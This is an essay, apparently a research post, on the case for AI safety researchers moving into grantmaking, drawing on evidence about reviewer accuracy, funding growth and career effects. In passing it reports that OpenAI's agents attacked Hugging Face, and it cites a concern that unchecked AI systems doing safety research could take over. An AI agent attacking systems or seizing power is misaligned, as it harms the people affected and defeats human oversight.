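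Anthropic has since gone public, listing on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The co-founders' pledges, worth $112 billion at the offer price, were therefore worth about $150 billion at the opening and $131 billion at the close. Staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

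Giving has grown much more slowly than these fortunes. Reich said the OpenAI Foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than 0.5% of the value of its stake. Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026, about twice its 2025 total, but most of its money has historically come from the founders of Good Ventures, not from the new AI fortunes.

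Berger expects historically large increases in giving for AI safety, and even a small share of the forecast would require many more staff. He compares $40 billion a year to four or five Gates Foundations, and Reich put the Gates Foundation's staff at one or two thousand. With similar staffing, the new donors would need 4,000–10,000 people, including many who don't make grants. If 5% of the money went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year and need 200–500 people, several times Hazell's estimate of its current number of grantmakers. If donors gave at Reich's lower rate, the same share would be only $200–300 million a year, less than Coefficient committed in August 2026 alone. Existing funders could probably handle that with modest hiring.

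Donors could also spend large sums in ways that need few grantmakers. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that funders should aim to spend $1–50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two or three years. Higher salaries and faster growth won't absorb that much, so it proposes very large grants for using AI systems to do safety work. If those systems do the work well, research could grow without a matching increase in researchers, and a handful of grantmakers could direct billions. Their choice of which few projects to fund would then matter a great deal.

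*philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* uses Ransohoff's forecast to argue for starting more projects. Berger thinks donors who already have money should spend it faster, partly because the most cost-effective gaps may be gone once other donors arrive. If he is right, grantmakers who start after the new money arrives may find fewer obvious opportunities than those who start now, while good founders will have more funders competing to support them.

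## How well can a grantmaker tell good grants from bad ones?

Apart from getting money out sooner, a grantmaker adds value only if she picks or creates better projects than her replacement would. So the case for grantmaking depends heavily on whether some people are better at this than others, and whether anyone can tell who they are.

### Why grantmakers learn slowly from results

A grantmaker who funds a new research group in 2026 may not know until 2029 whether the group was any good. By then she will have made dozens of other grants using the same instincts.

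She will also see only part of the outcome. Grantmakers check in with grantees but rarely follow the people they turned down, so they can notice a bad grant much more easily than a bad rejection. Rejected applicants can be followed, though. In *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008) tracked the publications of 668 applicants to a European fellowship in molecular biology, 538 of them rejected, and 297 applicants to a programme for young group leaders, 258 of them rejected. But if the winners publish more, the money may be part of the reason. To separate good selection from the effect of the money, a funder could draw lots among proposals near its funding bar and follow both the winners and the losers.

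Much of what a grantmaker hears about a project comes from the people running it, who want another grant. Hazell found dishonesty much rarer than he had expected, but even honest grantees usually say more about what went well than about what went badly.

The hardest problem is that nobody can measure whether a grant reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. A malaria funder can count cases in the places where it works, but an AI catastrophe would happen once or not at all, and neither result would show how much a particular grant had changed the odds. Grantmakers therefore look at papers, hires, new laws and expert opinions, which may have little to do with the risk. Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) studied past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, because many were too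 vague to judge and it could be hard to find out what had happened even for the precise ones.

### Why 40 grants are too few

Many AI safety funders practise hits-based giving, which means they accept many failed grants because they expect a few large successes to outweigh them. This can be sensible, but it makes a grantmaker's skill harder to judge.

Suppose a hit is worth 20 times as much per dollar as a grant at the funding bar, and every other grant is worthless. If one grantmaker picks hits 10% of the time and another 5% of the time, the first one's grants average twice the bar and the second one's average exactly the bar. If each makes 40 grants of $1 million, the difference between them is worth as much as $40 million of grants at the bar.

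Yet the better grantmaker can expect only four hits and the weaker one two, so luck can easily hide the difference in skill. The better one will get three hits or fewer 42% of the time, and the weaker one will get four or more 14% of the time. The weaker one will match or beat the better one about a quarter of the time.

The table shows what a funder could conclude from one person's record if the funder initially thought she was equally likely to be either type.

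| Hits in 40 grants | Chance of this score with a 10% hit rate | Chance of this score with a 5% hit rate | Probability that she is the better type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 27% | 20% |
| 2 | 14% | 28% | 34% |
| 3 | 20% | 19% | 52% |
| 4 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 3% | 83% |
| 6 | 11% | 1% | 91% |

A funder learns almost nothing about a grantmaker from three successful grants. Each extra success roughly doubles the odds that she is the better type, so one lucky or unlucky grant can change her reputation.

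With 150 grants, the funder could treat 13 or more hits as a sign of skill. This rule would identify the better grantmaker about 75% of the time and wrongly promote the weaker one about 4% of the time. But at ten grants a year, 150 grants take 15 years, and the last ones will need a few more years to show results. The example also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that people agree on what a hit is and that both grantmakers choose from equally good projects. In practice, one may cover a field full of strong researchers while the other tries to build a field from nothing.

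### What funders have checked about their own grants

The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants to AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term prospects. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out how the grants from two of its rounds had turned out at least two years later. He excluded five grants for conflicts of interest, which left 23 worth about $804,000.

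| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, and the outcomes of six were unknown. The success rate is therefore between 48%, if all six failed, and 74%, if all six succeeded. Sempere at first counted a lack of information against a grantee, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

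Sempere based his ratings mostly on short internet searches. He gave one of the better ratings to a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for making videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. That is cheap for the number of viewers, but Sempere pointed out that the value depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors or change society more broadly, which is difficult to measure. He rated a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's own account.

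The review was worth doing, and Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done it. But it provides little evidence about selection skill, because it doesn't include rejected applicants or a second grantmaker for comparison, and a project can meet expectations because they were low. Its most useful finding for a new grantmaker is probably that people who had already done similar work did significantly better. But anyone can check an applicant's record, so a grantmaker who relies on it will be easy to replace.

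Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has tested its staff more systematically. Its grant write-ups have an optional section for predictions, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyses these predictions. Staff had made 2,850 by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, they had marked 743 as true or false.

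The Brier score measures the accuracy of predictions by averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% prediction therefore scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, which is 13% better than always answering 50%. Untrained first-year participants in a forecasting tournament scored about 0.21.

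The staff were well calibrated, meaning that things they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. The exception was events they thought more than 90% likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of those predictions. The staff were weaker at resolution, which means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. They scored 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25, so their probabilities only slightly separated the predictions that came true from those that didn't.

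Prieto reports that most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes, so staff could perhaps do better if they spent longer on them. But staff usually scored their own predictions, and may have picked easy questions or decided unclear cases in their own favour. The data cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including farm animal welfare and pandemics, but only the grants it made. Most of the forecasts were about milestones such as hiring, and a grantmaker could predict all of these correctly and still fund an organisation that makes no difference to AI risk.

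### What science funders have found

Science funders have much more data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most public medical research in America, asks panels of scientists to score proposals. Li and Agha (2015) compared these scores with the results of more than 130,000 grants made between 1980 and 2008. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. This held after they controlled for the researcher's publications, earlier grants and institution, so the reviewers seem to have noticed something that wasn't on the researcher's CV.

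A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in how productive the grants were. If one picks a grant with above-median citations and another from the lower half, the first will have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

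The two findings are compatible. Reviewers can tell serious proposals from weak ones, and scores in the top 2% were associated with more citations. But reviewers could hardly rank the proposals between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH might as well identify the best fifth and choose among them by lottery.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed a proposal than on what it proposed. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, found that discussion brought the reviewers into agreement with their own panel but not with other panels. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would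 produce, and anything below 0.67 is unreliable. Individual reviewers began at 0.08. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them.

Members of small grantmaking teams talk to each other constantly, so when five colleagues agree that a proposal is good, they may not have reached that view independently. Four of them may be repeating a reason they heard from the fifth.

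The reviewers in the experiment had a hard task. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had funded every proposal, some at once and others after revision, so none was terrible. But agreement was still low in a later experiment, in which 412 scientists each judged three of 48 proposals, half of which the NIH had rejected.

Funders in other countries have similar trouble. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* Differences between applications explained only 18–29% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores. They estimate that a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to get a reliable average score. Subject experts disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Some of this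 disagreement may be healthy, since an expert can notice a problem that others miss.

*Applicants as reviewers* (2026) compares two ways of judging the same set of proposals. A conventional panel chose 11, and applicants reviewing each other chose ten. Only three proposals were on both lists, although the panel process had shortlisted nine of the applicants' ten choices. The two groups agreed fairly well on which proposals deserved close consideration but chose mostly different winners.

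### Does this carry over to AI safety?

AI safety grantmakers have some advantages over an NIH panel, whose reviewers mostly read a document. Grantmakers can interview applicants, call people who have worked with them, change the plan, and stop paying if the project goes badly. Open calls in AI safety also attract a wider range of applicants than the NIH does, so there are more proposals that are obviously weak and can be screened out.

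Scott Alexander saw this wider range when he gave away $1.5 million through his blog, as he describes in *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*. He received 656 applications on topics from antibiotics to gender norms. To rate the biology proposals, he recruited five people who knew the field, most of them through social connections. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement, while his own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. He took this as a sign that the committee's ratings reflected something real.

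It probably had, though the five could have agreed and still been wrong, and some of them were friends. The biologists had also checked only the science, and they missed things. One of Alexander's friends, an angel investor, looked at a project they had recommended and asked why its previous backer wasn't funding it again and what had happened to an impressive executive who no longer appeared in its reports. Alexander thinks a grantmaker should at least be able to do better than the rule "fund prestigious people who other prestigious people like", which is harder than it sounds.

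So AI safety grantmakers can probably screen out bad proposals at least as well as science reviewers can, but so can the people who would replace them. The leverage argument holds only if grantmakers are better than their replacements at choosing between proposals that all look good, which is where the science reviewers did worst. The NIH studies also measured success by publications and citations, but a paper could collect thousands of citations and still speed up dangerous AI research.

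Reviewers may be especially bad at spotting the large successes that hits-based giving relies on. When 142 faculty members at a medical research university judged 150 proposals, they gave lower ranks to ideas that were more novel, and doubts about feasibility explained only a small part of this. In a study of 808 papers that were submitted to three journals and eventually published somewhere, the journals had rejected the 14 that went on to be cited most, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. A grantmaker who likes strange ideas could do better than a committee at spotting these successes, or could fund more strange ideas that don't work.

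### A little skill can be worth a lot

None of this makes selection skill worthless, because small advantages add up over a large budget. Suppose a funder accepts the better-looking half of its proposals, all of which are the same size. If its scores follow a bell curve, the average value of what it accepts, relative to the average proposal, is roughly:

Average value = 1 + 0.8 × r × s

Here r is the correlation between the grantmaker's scores and the true value of the projects (not, as earlier, the value of a researcher). The standard deviation of the projects' value divided by its mean is s, which measures how widely the projects vary. If a few projects are far better than the rest, s might be 3.

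If a grantmaker's scores have a correlation of 0.1, they explain 1% of the variation, as scores did in the NIH's top fifth. With an s of 3, this grantmaker's choices are still 24% better than random ones. A grantmaker with a correlation of 0.15, whose scores explain slightly over 2% of the variation, does 36% better than random, which is about 10% better than the first grantmaker. In the earlier example, a 10% improvement was worth $3 million on a $30 million budget.

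A grantmaker could plausibly be slightly better than others at picking good grants, and that would be enough to make grantmaking valuable for someone who is hard to replace. But nobody could detect such a small advantage in a person's record. A funder would be hiring and promoting people for a skill it can't observe, and confident candidates may have no more of it than those who doubt themselves.

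### When can a grantmaker trust her gut?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about how far to trust expert intuition. Kahneman studied experts' errors, while Klein admired the intuition of people like fire commanders. When they worked on the question together, they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or predict politics decades ahead mostly don't. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

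A grantmaker finds out within a year or so whether a founder hired the people he promised to hire, answered emails and finished the first project. After 50 founders she may well have a feel for who will deliver, and she can check it against references. She gets no such feedback on whether a finished project makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Even if she is excellent at picking founders who deliver, that is little evidence that she can pick projects that reduce the risk, although she will probably feel equally sure of both judgments.

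This may favour people who have already practised elsewhere. Someone who has supervised 20 research projects has closely watched many plans succeed or fail, and can use that experience from the start. She won't know from it which research agenda matters, but few other candidates will know that either.

### MATS and OpenAI

Grantmakers who argue that their work has a strong record often start with the $250,000 grant in 2019 that led to MATS. If the programme's alumni figures are right, the grant was a bargain, but a success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of skill. A funder that made 1,000 small grants, 1% of which turned into something remarkable, would have ten such successes whether it chose the grants carefully or at random.

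Berger describes MATS as one of many important grantees that didn't look important at the start. If so, nobody at the funder could have picked it out in advance. That is a good reason to give small sums to many promising people and then more to those who do well, which is easier than predicting who will succeed and is roughly what happened with MATS. It also means that whoever approved the first grant deserves less of the credit. A funder could show skill by publishing what its staff predicted when they made the grant, along with all its other grants from that year.

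The other famous case, which critics often bring up, is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In 2017 it committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy hoped that a close relationship would help make a leading AI developer more careful. Critics think the grant lent respectability to a company that went on to speed up the race to build powerful AI. Defenders can answer that OpenAI had much richer backers and would have grown anyway, and that a board seat was worth seeking.

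Nine years after the grant, there is plenty of information about what OpenAI has done. Its agents have attacked Hugging Face, and its foundation may spend $250 million on AI safety in a single year. People who know all this still disagree about whether the grant did good or harm, because they disagree about what OpenAI would have been like without it. A grantmaker can't assume that such questions will eventually be settled, even for the largest and best-known grants.

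One bad grant is also no better evidence of a grantmaker's judgment than one good grant. If the OpenAI grant was harmful, it may have been a reasonable bet that went wrong, or a mistake that a better grantmaker would have foreseen. But the 40-grant example didn't allow for harmful grants, since the worst a grant could do was nothing. If some grants do serious harm, a grantmaker's record depends on her rare disasters as well as her rare successes, and she will have seen even fewer disasters.

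### Would formal criteria help?

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, accused AI safety funders of judging governance proposals by instinct. Several of them had rejected his group, and it had to close. He published their rejection emails, which contained no scores or benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, for example, had told him that it admired the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. He had expected a process more like the one used for homelessness programmes he had helped run, where a written rubric gave up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing the promised number of flats.

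He had a grievance, but he sent the five largest institutional funders a draft so they could correct mistakes, and he says none of the corrections changed his main point. Open Philanthropy does publish criteria for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgement. But it says it weighs them "holistically", which he took to mean that applicants still can't tell what would be enough to get a grant.

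In response to the critic, one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any fund that works well has formal criteria. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would do things just to earn points, such as booking hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. A third had once liked the idea of estimating how much each project reduces the chance of catastrophe per dollar, but now thought such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly have to rely on their best guesses. The critic replied that a funder can add points for the quality of meetings, and can overrule the total as long as it explains why.

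Evidence from science funding gives little support to the idea that rubrics make grantmakers more accurate. NIH reviewers use an official rubric, and they still disagree on every part of it. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured reviews would help, but only a little. Rubrics work best where people can measure success, as with grants that provide flats for homeless people. An AI safety grantmaker can count meetings or laws, but those counts are a poor measure of how much a grant reduced AI risk.

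His argument is stronger if the purpose is to learn. A funder that scores each proposal can check three years later whether those with higher scores did better. The Long-Term Future Fund already does something close to this. Its managers rate applications from −5 to +5, and it funds those whose average is above a threshold, most recently 2.9. Rejected applications get scores too, so the fund could also check what happened to those that narrowly missed the threshold. One EA Forum commenter has suggested an easy but expensive test that doesn't require waiting for results, in which several grantmakers independently judge a random sample of the highest-impact grants. One grantmaker could stand in for another if their judgments agree, but if they disagree, not all of them can be judging well.

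### Is feedback any better in research?

In day-to-day work, researchers get feedback faster than grantmakers do. A researcher who thinks she has found a way to detect when an AI model is lying can test it and may discover within a week that it does no better than guessing. She can run dozens of experiments in the time it takes a grantmaker to learn how one grant went. Colleagues read her code, reviewers criticize her paper, and other teams try to reproduce the result. This is close to the kind of practice Kahneman and Klein had in mind, so she will learn fairly quickly whether she is good at research.

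A researcher who builds a lie detector for AI models won't learn whether her research matters. The detector may work on today's models and fail on the ones that could cause a catastrophe, or an AI company may use it to justify releasing something dangerous. Neither she nor her funder can settle this by counting citations. Policy advocates have the same problem, since they know when a bill has passed but may never know whether it prevented anything.

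Both careers therefore involve a bet on what will reduce the risk, and neither gives much feedback on whether it was right. But a mediocre researcher will probably learn that she is mediocre, and can move to work that suits her better. A mediocre grantmaker with a few lucky grants could direct hundreds of millions of dollars over a career without anyone noticing how little she added. She would also have given up work in which she could have seen how she compared with other people.

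## What happens to research skills and career options after years of grantmaking?

After a few years of making grants, a researcher may be out of practice at technical work, have outdated opinions about the field, and have a gap in her public record of results. Being out of practice matters little unless she goes back to research, but outdated opinions make her a worse grantmaker straight away. The gap in her record matters when an employer who doesn't know her has to decide whether to hire her.

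### What grantmakers say they lose

Jake Mendel gave up the most research practice. He was a research scientist at Apollo Research until he joined the funder in November 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel*. A year later, he wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that he didn't plan to have any papers under his name in the foreseeable future. He had less time for low-level technical detail, but he still read papers, went to conferences and talked to leading researchers about their work.

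Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at the same funder, worries more about losing touch. Brewer's *A personal take on why (and why not) to work on AI* calls stagnating views an "occupational hazard". Grantmakers have less time than researchers to follow new work, and there is always another grant to investigate. Brewer forms opinions mostly by talking to experts and weighing their arguments. Managers know about the problem and want to help, but Brewer tells applicants to decide whether they can accept it.

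A difference between the two jobs may explain this. Coefficient has many generalists and few technical specialists, so it has good reason to keep Mendel on technical questions. A generalist who has to learn about tort law one month and European hiring the next will find it harder to stay current in any one subject.

80,000 Hours warns that grantmakers find it hard to build a public portfolio because they do much of their thinking in private and some of their research is too sensitive to publish, and that their career capital may not transfer outside AI safety. Brewer adds that the job is so new that nobody knows what normally comes after it, apart from promotion at the same funder.

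Joe Carlsmith wrote a great deal under his own name while working at Coefficient, which shows that someone at a funder can keep publishing. But his job was research into the big questions behind the funder's priorities, not grantmaking. He also did most of his website writing outside working hours, and he says it took real time and energy away from his work for the funder.

Brewer and Mendel were both recruiting, so they had little reason to exaggerate these drawbacks. But they can't say much about the effect of many years of grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's *Catherine Brewer* lists a July 2024 start date, so both grantmakers wrote after little more than a year in the job. Brewer had previously been a student organiser and a summer research fellow, so had much less research practice to lose than Mendel.

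### What they gain

Grantmakers learn how organisations work. Coefficient's Alex Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that a board member might see the inner workings of one organisation, while a grantmaker could see ten at once. Brewer thinks grantmaking is good practice for other jobs because grantmakers watch organisations succeed and fail in ways that aren't obvious from outside, and have to defend their opinions to leading people in the field. Junior grantmakers can get a lot of responsibility quickly. In the first year on the job, Brewer wrote a request for proposals on testing AI models, and colleagues at a similar stage handled complicated grants of over $10 million.

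Grantmaking experience is probably most useful to someone who wants to start or run an organisation, because she will have read many budgets and plans and seen which ones failed. It is less useful to someone who wants to go back to running experiments.

Grantmakers also meet senior researchers and policy experts who have little public profile and would otherwise be hard to reach. But it is difficult to know how many of these contacts will last, because some people will be less keen to talk once a grantmaker no longer has money to give. Brewer describes going for what seemed to be a friendly walk and finding that the other person wanted to pitch a project.

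### How much would it cost to go back?

A researcher whose work is worth $500,000 a year might add $600,000 a year as a grantmaker, as in the earlier example with a $30 million budget. Switching for three years would then add $300,000 in value. But if she returned to research and was half as productive in her first year back and three-quarters as productive in her second, the lost work would be worth $375,000, more than the gain from switching.

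But she may never return. If there is only a 40% chance that she does, the expected loss is $150,000, and switching is still worthwhile. Lost practice therefore matters most when the two careers are close in value and she is likely to go back.

A junior researcher gives up more because she would have been improving. If her research would have become 10% more valuable each year, three years of it would have been worth about $1.66 million instead of $1.5 million. This difference cuts the advantage of grantmaking by slightly more than half, not counting how much better she would have been in the fourth year.

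Outdated technical opinions can be expensive even if she stays in grantmaking. In the same example, she makes the funder's grants 10% better, and the next candidate would have made them 8% better. If her knowledge becomes so outdated that she improves them by only 7%, the funder would gain $300,000 a year in value by replacing her with a newcomer who improves them by 8%. Experience may make up for this, since she could be getting better at judging founders while her technical opinions get worse. These numbers are invented, but her advantage over the next candidate is small enough that a modest decline would eliminate it.

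### Scientists who went to a funder and came back

The best data come from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research outside medicine. It borrows academics from their universities to run peer review and help decide which projects to fund. These academics, called rotators, can stay for up to two years, then two more if both sides benefit, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA case study* (2022). NSF's *Rotator Program* tells applicants that they will bring useful insights back to their universities.

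In *Learning by Seconding*, Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein (2019) tested this by measuring how much NSF money rotators' colleagues raised. They compared 101 scientists in departments with a returning rotator to 330 similar scientists in similar departments without one. None of these scientists had won NSF money in the five years before the rotator left. In the five years after the rotator came back, those in the rotators' departments each raised about $138,000 more than the comparison group, which averaged $69,000 per scientist.

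The rotators pointed colleagues to suitable NSF programmes, read their drafts and explained what reviewers wanted. They helped most when they had been in the department a long time or worked on similar topics. Kolympiris et al. also checked for favouritism and found that grants won by rotators' colleagues in 2009 led to about as many papers and citations as other NSF grants, so the agency probably wasn't lowering its standards for them.

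The study covers only 37 rotators, and universities didn't choose them at random. It also measures money, not scientific progress. The NSF doesn't get a larger budget when one department writes better proposals, so some of the $138,000 presumably came at the expense of other applicants. A former AI safety grantmaker could similarly help a research group raise money, but this would help the field only if the group used the money better than whoever would otherwise have received it.

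The evidence about the rotators themselves is much weaker. Kolympiris and colleagues concluded from interviews that a rotator's own research usually suffers, at least in the short term, but they didn't measure how much or for how long. They did find that rotators had slowed down before going to the NSF. Rotators had earlier published slightly more than their colleagues, but in the five years before the move they published about 9 papers each, compared with 23 for their colleagues.

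Some scientists may take a job at a funder because their research has already slowed down. Anyone who compares former grantmakers with people who stayed in research could easily blame grantmaking for a decline that started earlier.

A follow-up study suggests that knowledge gained at a funder goes out of date too. In *The value of insiders as mentors*, Hoenen and Kolympiris (2020) found that new assistant professors in departments with a returning rotator raised about $200,000 more than similar new hires elsewhere, nearly half an average first NSF grant. But the benefit came mostly in the first two years after the rotator's return and then declined. Hoenen and Kolympiris think this is because the NSF keeps changing, so recent knowledge of it helps more than a general sense of how grants work.

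AI safety funders change their priorities at least as quickly, so what a former grantmaker knows about a particular funder may not be useful for long. Her experience of judging people and plans should stay useful longer, but neither study measured that.

Rotators also have an easier return than most AI safety grantmakers would. They are usually away for only one or two years, and their university jobs are waiting for them, whereas a researcher who resigns from a safety nonprofit to make grants has no guaranteed job to return to. An older NSF guide describes a scheme that let rotators with an approved plan keep some time, and possibly travel and research money, for their own research. Having a job to go back to also makes it easier for rotators to leave the NSF. *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* (Harvey and Hiar, 2025) reported that the agency's 2025 freeze on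 staff travel threatened to drive them away.

### Why DARPA makes its program managers leave

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, goes further: it makes every program manager leave and prints their leaving date on their badge. DARPA's *Program Managers* says they typically serve for less than five years.

DARPA (2016), describing its own methods, says these short terms are probably the most important reason it continues to innovate. Program managers work faster because they have little time to finish what they came to do. One office director thought people become more cautious the longer they stay in one place. Staff who remember an idea failing years ago may also reject it, even though new technology has since made it possible. New managers have no loyalty to their predecessors' projects, so they find it easier to cancel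 the ones that aren't working.

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who ran an $80 million DARPA programme on software that is hard to hack, gives two more reasons for short terms in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021): nobody stays long enough to build an empire, and after a while the agency has probably used up a manager's surprising ideas. Ken Gabriel, then DARPA's acting director, told a Senate subcommittee that keeping cybersecurity specialists for a long time may not be good for them or the agency, according to ExecutiveGov.

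Fixed terms could also help with slow feedback, because a funder that can't tell its best grantmakers from its lucky ones can at least limit how long anyone controls the money. DARPA has this problem too. The same office director said 30% of new hires turn out to be "amazing", but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

DARPA's account is only the agency's view of itself. DARPA also gives its managers unusual freedom and large budgets, and nobody has tested what would happen if they stayed for ten years. Short terms would make staffing harder for AI safety funders. One DARPA office director estimated that a quarter of the staff leave each year. At that rate, Coefficient, which already has trouble filling posts, would need to hire about 11 people a year to keep its AI-focused teams at 43.

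For someone choosing a career, the terms of the exchange matter more than the deadline. Tufts University kept paying Fisher while she was at DARPA, DARPA reimbursed Tufts, and she kept her tenure. DARPA also lets academics on these terms spend one day a week working for their universities, for example supervising PhD students. An AI safety funder could offer similar terms if research organisations agreed to hold people's jobs open. Researchers worried about losing their skills might then be more willing to spend two years making grants.

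### Where former AI safety funders' staff went next

Former Coefficient staff have gone on to work in research, in policy and at other funders. Carlsmith described his move in a farewell post, and Holden Karnofsky described his in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, according to her staff page there.

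| Person | Work at Coefficient | Next job | Date of move | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Ran the organisation, then worked on AI risk | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank | 2024 | *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* |
| Joe Carlsmith | Research on the funder's big-picture questions | Anthropic | Announced November 2025 | Carlsmith |
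| Ajeya Cotra | Led technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, then worked on strategy | METR, assessing the risk that people lose control of AI | 2025 or later | METR |
| Julian Hazell | Grantmaker for two and a half years | Head of AI strategy at the Astralis Foundation, another funder | By August 2026 | 80,000 Hours |

Karnofsky later moved to Anthropic. Other funders' staff have made similar moves. Joel Becker, for example, made AI safety grants with Manifund for two years before joining METR.

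None of these people left the field. This fits the warning that a grantmaker's career capital may not transfer outside AI safety, but they may have wanted to keep working on the problem. They also had unusual advantages. Karnofsky ran the largest funder in the field, and Carlsmith and Cotra were known for their own research and writing. A junior grantmaker who leaves after three years and struggles to find work is unlikely to post about it publicly.

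Their moves show that people can go from a funder to direct work, but not that someone can stop doing experiments, make grants for several years and then resume her research at the same level. Cotra has a technical post at METR, but she works on threats and risk assessment, which is close to what she did before. Mendel would be a better test if he returned to research, but he is still at Coefficient, now as a senior program officer.

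### Does automation make research practice less valuable?

AI systems could change what a researcher loses by leaving research for grantmaking. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 60 spent writing code and running experiments, 20 choosing and designing the study, and 20 checking the results. If an AI system does the coding and experiments with six hours of supervision, the researcher's total falls to 46 hours, almost nine-tenths of it spent on design and checking.

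On one reading, this makes time away from research less of a disadvantage. A returning grantmaker won't know the latest tools, but the people who stayed will have learned them only recently. She will also have spent years choosing between plans, delegating the work and looking for problems in reports from people who want to please her, which may be quite similar to supervising a group of AI agents.

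On the other reading, hands-on practice becomes more valuable because people need it to check what AI systems produce. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says that checking everything AI systems do in safety research slows the work down, but that people who stop checking may give the systems the power to take over. She thinks a crucial step is to find a setup in which people can safely rely on the results.

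Someone who can quickly spot a bad result would then be very valuable. Suppose an AI agent reports that its new lie detector catches 95% of lies. A researcher who has built lie detectors might immediately check whether some of the test examples were also in the training data. A grantmaker who has spent four years reading summaries might not think to. If AI systems produce ten times as many results, this kind of mistake will become more common unless the systems are much more careful than people.

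Which of these readings is right depends on whether people can stay good at checking research after they stop doing it. A funder could test this by planting errors in AI-written studies and giving the same studies to working researchers and to former researchers who now make grants. If the grantmakers found nearly as many errors, lost practice would matter much less than people fear. Without such a test, the case for staying in practice looks stronger for experimental work, where many mistakes are obvious only to someone who has made them. For choosing which questions to study, a grantmaker's wider view may be worth as much as recent practice.

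Funders will also need people who can check research. If they start giving very large grants for automated safety research, a grantmaker who can't tell a sound result from a merely plausible one could waste a lot of money. A technically skilled grantmaker would then be more valuable than she is now, but only if she kept doing research, perhaps for one day a week, as academics at DARPA can.

How soon powerful AI arrives also matters. If it arrives within three years, a researcher who becomes a grantmaker now may never have a chance to return, so she loses the research she would have done in those years but almost nothing from being out of practice. If it takes fifteen years, she has plenty of time to retrain. Lost practice would hurt most if she returned after four or five years, when the field urgently needed people to check automated research and she was still relearning how to do it.

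## What do people who have moved between grantmaking and direct work report?

Several people who have worked at funders have publicly explained why they left, joined or stayed. They talk about impact, but their managers, their colleagues and the kind of thinking they enjoy often seem to have mattered just as much.

### Why some grantmakers left

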